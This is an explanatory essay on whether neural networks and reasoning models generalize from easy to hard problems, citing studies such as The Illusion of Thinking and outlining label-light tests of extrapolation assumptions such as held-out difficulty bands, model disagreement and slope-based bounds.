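*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed study, tested existing reasoning models and didn't train any. These models write out a long line of reasoning before they answer. The study used four puzzles of adjustable size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, but the rules stay the same, so the difficulty axis is the number of steps.

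Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, was almost always right with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight or more disks, which take at least 255, the solutions in its reasoning were nearly all wrong. The other models' accuracy also fell to almost zero beyond some size on each puzzle. Near that point they began to write less reasoning, although most still had plenty of their 64,000 tokens left. Giving them the solution algorithm didn't help, so finding a method can't have been their only difficulty.

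*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose acknowledgments credit the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing, argues that the original study mistook limits on output for limits on reasoning. It adds that some of the puzzles were impossible to solve and that solution length is a poor measure of difficulty.

The first objection is valid for large puzzles. If each move takes ten tokens to write, the solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000 tokens and can't fit within the output limit. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,600, so the limit probably doesn't explain failures at that size.

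The impossible cases are in the River Crossing puzzle, in which pairs of actors and agents cross a river under certain restrictions. The boat held three people in every puzzle with more than three pairs, and six or more pairs cannot cross in a boat that size, so failures on those puzzles are not evidence of a model's limits. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet already failed with three pairs, which can cross in 11 moves.

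Shojaee and colleagues largely agree with the third objection. Their model could make about a hundred correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi, but only about four in River Crossing. They suspect that larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web and therefore in the training data. They use size only to compare versions of the same puzzle.

A drop to nearly zero means that each move became less reliable, not just that longer solutions have more chances for a single wrong move to make them wrong. If the error rate per move stayed the same, a model that solves 97% of puzzles with 31 moves would still solve about 78% of those with 255 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, although it got more than 100 moves right with 10. This fits the earlier finding that a learned step can stop working in a longer run.

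These models are well over a year old, so current models may not fail at the same sizes. The study also doesn't show how far the models were extrapolating, because nobody outside the companies knows which puzzle sizes were in the training data.

### Bringing out an old ability or extending it

A model that trains on easy problems and then solves hard ones may not have extrapolated. It may have learned to solve the hard ones in pretraining, so that the easy examples only led it to use this ability, a process researchers call elicitation.

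Researchers can look for elicitation by giving the model many attempts before the extra training. If it sometimes succeeds, training may only have to make those successes more frequent. Shojaee and colleagues compared reasoning models with versions that don't write long reasoning, giving both the same total number of tokens. On 500 MATH problems, the versions without long reasoning were about as likely as the reasoning models to find the right answer in at least one attempt. The reasoning models did better on newer competition problems and medium-sized puzzles. Elicitation could therefore explain most of their success on MATH, but perhaps not on the puzzles.

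Repeated attempts can also show that a model has little untapped ability. In OMEGA, researchers gave leading models from early 2025 up to 32 attempts at problems about distributing letters among containers. Success approached 100% at low difficulty levels but was zero at level 6, even though a standard method would need to track only 36 intermediate states in the example they checked.

A second sign of elicitation is that the difficulty of the training problems hardly matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studies distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's feedback on its own answers. Training on grade-school word problems and training on very hard mathematics both led to large improvements, with final averages less than two points apart. If the models were mainly learning new methods from the problems, we would expect a larger difference. Both generally did worse than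 training on a mixture of difficulties, though, so the choice of problems had some effect.

*Cog-DRIFT* (2026) provides limited evidence of easy-to-hard generalization because its training and test questions were versions of the same problems. It starts with problems so hard that the model can't produce correct solutions to learn from, and rewrites them as multiple-choice or fill-in questions. After training on its correct solutions to these easier versions, the model solved between 11% and 19% of the originals. Writing the easier versions required the correct answers, so the method is useful only when someone already has them.

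To rule out elicitation, researchers have to control all of the model's training data. *Protoreasoning in Tiny Transformers* comes close to this by training small models on generated problems. *Nothing from Something* (2026) does it for a very simple case, training models built like GPT-2, an early language model, on arithmetic with positive single digits and testing them on zero. The models failed with or without earlier training on ordinary text, but those with the earlier training needed only about half as many examples with zero to reach the same accuracy as the others.

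Zero is next to 1 on the number line, but a language model receives it as a separate symbol, so there is no quantity to extrapolate linearly. For these models, handling zero was therefore more like a step they hadn't learned than like handling a smaller number. Earlier training on text made that step easier to learn, but the models still had to learn it.

### High scores on hard benchmarks

The strongest models of 2026 do very well on mathematics far harder than anything in these experiments. This doesn't by itself show easy-to-hard generalization, because their training data, which their developers don't publish in full, include hard problems. *Nothing from Something* notes that, as far as its researchers know, reasoning models have trained on large amounts of mathematics similar in kind and complexity to their test problems.

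Some test problems may have been in the training data. Shojaee and colleagues point out that people did better on the 2025 edition of AIME, an American mathematics competition, than on the 2024 edition, while models did worse on the 2025 edition. One possible reason is that the models had already seen the 2024 problems. Hase and colleagues couldn't rule out this kind of leak for the open models they used, and neither could Kordi and colleagues.

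Testing on secret or newly written problems prevents leaks into the training data, but it doesn't show what range of problems the model was trained on. A problem can be new to a model that has trained on thousands of others that are just as hard and use the same methods. Solving it is still impressive and useful, but it's generalization within the training range.

Elicitation may be enough for a user who has labels only for easy problems if pretraining covered the hard subject, as it probably did for college science. Elicitation is a much weaker reason to trust answers to questions that nobody has solved. Hase and colleagues warn that their results may not carry over to unsolved scientific questions, because they could test the model only on questions people had already answered.

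## Testing an extrapolation assumption when hard answers are missing

A user who can't measure the error on hard problems can still look for evidence against the assumption they rely on, and several tests need few or no labels for those problems. The user should first find out whether they need the assumption at all.

### When someone can check the answer

Some answers are hard to find but easy to check. A user can follow a proposed route through a maze, and a program such as Lean can check every step of a formal proof. If the check is sound, an answer that passes is correct no matter how far the problem is outside the training range. The user can then trust the answer without an extrapolation assumption, but they still don't know how often the system will produce one that passes.

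The check has to cover the whole claim. Following a route shows that it reaches the goal, but not that it is the shortest. To prove that it is, the network can also supply a number d(v) for every node v, with 0 at the source. If d(v) ≤ d(u) + w(u,v) for every edge from u to v, adding these inequalities along any route from the source to the goal shows that its length is at least d(goal), so a route of exactly that length is a shortest one. Checking the inequalities takes one pass over the edges. A formal proof can also leave part of the claim unchecked, because the program that checks the proof can't verify that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

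### Saying what would count as failure

When nobody can check the answers, the first step is to name the difficulty axis and the assumption. For example, one measurement could disprove the claim that the module keeps adding the distance and the edge weight as routes get longer, whereas "the network generalizes" is too vague to test.

The user should also decide in advance how much error is acceptable and how far beyond the labeled data they want to extrapolate. Otherwise they may be tempted to pick a threshold that the network already meets. Naming an assumption determines which tests are relevant, but it provides no evidence that the assumption holds.

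### Holding out the hardest labelled problems

The second step is to sort the labelled problems into bands of difficulty, train on the easier bands and test on the hardest. Ordinary cross-validation tests only within the training range, and in the earlier sine experiment it sometimes selected polynomial features. When Aguilar and colleagues instead tested the same candidates on a strip just past that range, the periodic features scored best every time.

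Measurements from even a narrow strip outside the training range can help a lot, because the candidate functions diverge quickly. With noise of 0.1, a hundred measurements inside the range distinguish the sine from its degree-9 polynomial barely better than chance. A hundred spread evenly between π and 4 identify the right function with a probability of about 98%, because the root-mean-square gap between the two is nearly 30 times larger there.

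A single held-out band doesn't show how the error grows with distance. The numbers in the following example are invented. A user has labels for problems with 1 to 8 steps, wants to use the system on problems with 10, and can accept an error rate of 5%. They train three models on the same number of problems each and test each model on the labelled bands it hasn't seen.

| Trained on | One step further | Two steps further | Three steps further |
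|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 steps | 3% | – | – |
| 1–6 steps | 3% | 10% | – |
| 1–5 steps | 2% | 9% | 27% |

The models pass at a distance of one band and fail at two. A fourth model, trained on all eight bands, gets only 1% of new 8-step problems wrong, so the errors come from the distance and not from anything peculiar to 8-step problems. If the pattern continues, this model is good enough for 9 steps but not for 10. A user who had held out only one band would have seen the 3% and might have relied on the model at 10 steps.

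Each band also needs enough problems to estimate its error rate precisely. If the observed error rate is 3%, the upper limit on the true rate is about 8% with 100 problems and just below 5% with 500.

Pfister and Bühlmann (2024), in *Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference*, ran a similar test on real data. They predicted the leaf mass of trees from crown area, and the age of abalone (a shellfish) from body measurements. They split each dataset by size into eight groups and held out one group at a time. Standard methods gave intervals meant to contain 80% of the true values, which they did when the groups were random but not for some of the size groups, where they contained too few. Only holding out the smallest or largest group resembles a rise in difficulty, since the other groups have training data on both sides.

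Passing the test at one or two bands is evidence that the assumption holds near the edge of the labeled range. The assumption could still fail further out, for example if problems with 9 steps involve a kind of step that shorter problems don't.

### Testing the structure itself

Held-out errors show that a model fails but not why, so the third step is to test the assumed structure directly. The test method depends on which structure is assumed.

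For an aligned network, the user can feed a learned module inputs beyond its training range and measure how its output changes. If a ReLU module's output follows a straight line, that alone proves little, but the slopes are informative. In a shortest-path network, raising either the distance or the edge weight by 1 should raise the module's output by 1, including at the ratios of weight to distance that larger graphs produce. (For Bellman-Ford, the low loss that Nerem and colleagues require gives a guarantee without this test.) If the slopes are right, the network carries out the assumed step on those inputs, but harder problems may need a different step.

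To test for low-rank structure, the user needs a label for every combination of a chosen set of anchors and differences. They arrange these labels in a table and compute its singular values, which are the sizes of the product terms that add up to the table. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values. For the function (a + d)², with integers a and d from 0 to 4, the singular values are about 130, 10.7, 1.0, 0 and 0, so the rank is 3.

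Noise can hide a term. Random errors of about 0.5 in each answer would by themselves produce singular values of up to about 2, and the user might wrongly conclude that two terms are enough. The table must also be larger than the rank in question, since a table with three rows can't have a rank above 3. Even a clear result applies only to the anchors and differences in the table.

To test an assumption about input features, the user can fit a short polynomial formula in those features and measure its residual on a held-out band. In four settings that Aguilar and colleagues tested, including planetary orbits and chemical reactions, the correct features left a residual of at most 0.012 outside the training range, while the wrong ones left about 0.04 or more. The test can't rank features when the function has no short polynomial formula in any of them, as with tanh.

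A good fit inside the training range does not show that an assumption holds outside it. For a periodic function of several inputs, features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.004 inside the range, lower than the 0.008 for the exact features, but outside the range their error was about 30 times higher. A partly correct assumption can also be worse than none. Supplying periodic features for only some of four inputs gave an error of 0.50 to 0.60 outside the range, compared with 0.35 for a network without any such features.

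For a step-by-step procedure, the user can check whether each intermediate state follows from the one before. This check is useful because correct answers on easy problems don't show that a network follows the procedure. The insertion-sort network, for example, sorted lists without following insertion sort. Checking the states doesn't require the final answer. In Bellman-Ford, the user can recompute every new distance from the old ones. If the algorithm is correct and every step of a run is right, the answer is right too. A correct run is weaker evidence about the next problem, since a network can follow an algorithm for many steps before it makes a mistake.

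### Comparing independently trained models

The fourth step is to train several models independently and compare their answers on unlabeled hard problems. *Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement* (2021) proves that two training runs disagree, on average, exactly as often as one run is wrong, provided that the runs are calibrated as a group. Under group calibration, an answer given by 70% of runs, for example, is right 70% of the time.

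Suppose that, on every question in a set, 70% of runs answer A and 30% answer B. Two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42%. If A is right on 70% of the questions and B on the rest, a random run is wrong with probability 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7, which is also 42%. But if A is right on only 40%, the error is 54%, while two runs still disagree 42% of the time. If every run answers A and A is always wrong, no two runs disagree and the error is 100%.

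Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that the argument is circular in practice, because checking calibration on new data requires labels. They also found that calibration gets worse as the models disagree more. The disagreement rate also depends on how the runs differ. In an image experiment from the 2021 paper, networks trained on different data disagreed on 70% of the images and were wrong on 68%. Networks that differed only in their starting weights were wrong just as often but disagreed on only 59%.

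The method Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) present in *Agreement-on-the-Line* doesn't require calibration. They compared how often pairs of networks agreed on familiar images with how often they agreed on changed ones. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the pairs fell on a straight line for six of the eight main datasets, and the networks' accuracies fell on nearly the same line. A user can therefore estimate the line from unlabelled images and use it to predict accuracy on the changed ones.

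For example, one dataset contains new photographs collected to resemble CIFAR-10. For a network with 95% accuracy on the original images, the agreement line predicts 88.6% on the new ones, and the line through the measured accuracies gives 87.9%. For tissue images from another hospital and for wildlife photographs, the pairs scattered widely instead of forming a line, so a user could tell without any labels that the prediction may be unreliable. But these datasets mostly change how images look or where they come from, and the pattern may not hold when problems get harder.

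Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, found that such methods usually overestimate accuracy, by more when the true accuracy is lower. Instead of waiting for models to disagree by chance, they train a second model, the critic, to agree with the first on familiar inputs and disagree with it as much as possible on the new ones. Apart from an allowance for sampling error, their bound is

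error on new inputs ≤ error on familiar inputs + critic's disagreement on new inputs − critic's disagreement on familiar inputs.

If the first model gets 3% of familiar inputs wrong, and the critic disagrees with it on 2% of familiar inputs and 30% of new ones, the bound on the model's error on new inputs is 3 + (30 − 2) = 31%. The critic can use only linear functions of the first model's internal features. The bound assumes that the true answers differ from the model's predictions no more than the most divergent critic of this kind does. The bound held in nearly all of the researchers' image tests. But if a harder problem requires an idea that those features don't capture, the true answers may differ from the model's in ways that no such critic can reproduce.

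Language models can agree because they make the same errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge also tended to overrate weaker models, because it accepted the mistakes they shared.

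Shared errors also limit majority voting. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so correct answers were sometimes outvoted. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three companies' models. If their errors are equally large, averaging the three forecasts leaves 85% of a single forecast's error variance. With a correlation of 0.2, which is typical of human forecasters, it would leave 47%.

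Disagreement is more informative than agreement, because at most one of two conflicting answers can be right. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) compared 1,000 training runs on ImageNet, a large set of photographs. The runs were nearly equivalent on the usual test images but differed genuinely on images from changed distributions. A user can make agreement more informative by training models with different built-in assumptions. For example, a network with quadratic units would not repeat the mistake that ReLU networks share on x².

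### Computing bounds where slopes are limited

Sometimes the user can't justify a single prediction but can limit how fast the answer changes. The fifth step is then to compute a range of possible answers. Pfister and Bühlmann assume that the function is no more extreme outside the observed range than inside it. In the simplest version, with one input, its slope everywhere stays between the smallest slope m and the largest slope M in the data. If the data end at b, then for any x beyond b

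f(b) + m(x − b) ≤ f(x) ≤ f(b) + M(x − b).

Suppose the data run from 0 to 10, the slope stays between 1 and 3, and f(10) = 20. At x = 12 the answer must be between 22 and 26, and at x = 20 between 30 and 50. If the user needs a single number, the midpoint of the range has the smallest worst-case squared error.

The bounds can be wrong if the slope keeps rising. For x² observed between 0 and 2, the slope ranges from 0 to 4, so the bounds at x = 3 are 4 and 8, but the true value is 9. Pfister and Bühlmann also allow the assumption to apply to a higher derivative. The second derivative of x² is always 2, so limiting that derivative instead makes both bounds at x = 3 equal 9. The user has to choose which derivative to limit, and the data inside the range can't confirm that the limit holds outside it.

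Narrow bounds can therefore be wrong. Suppose the first route in the earlier graph, with two routes of lengths 7 and 8, grows by t. If the training data cover only t from 0 to 0.5, the shortest distance always has slope 1 in those data, and both bounds at t = 2 equal 9. The true distance is 8, because the second route is now shorter. Lengthening a road never reduces the shortest distance or increases it by more than the added length. A user who knows this can use slopes from 0 to 1 instead, which gives bounds of 7.5 and 9 that include the true value.

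On the tree and abalone data, intervals based on these bounds avoided the shortfall in the held-out size groups but were somewhat too wide. Pfister and Bühlmann take this as support for their assumption on those datasets, but acknowledge that any extrapolation guarantee rests on conditions that nobody can check.

A system can also use the width of the bounds to decide when to decline to answer. In simulations where the assumption held, predictions were accurate when the bounds were no wider than the typical noise, and much less accurate when they were wider. Width was a better guide than distance to the nearest training point, because some distant points still had narrow bounds. But the method needs a numerical answer that changes gradually with measurable inputs, so it can't be applied directly to a proof or a research plan.
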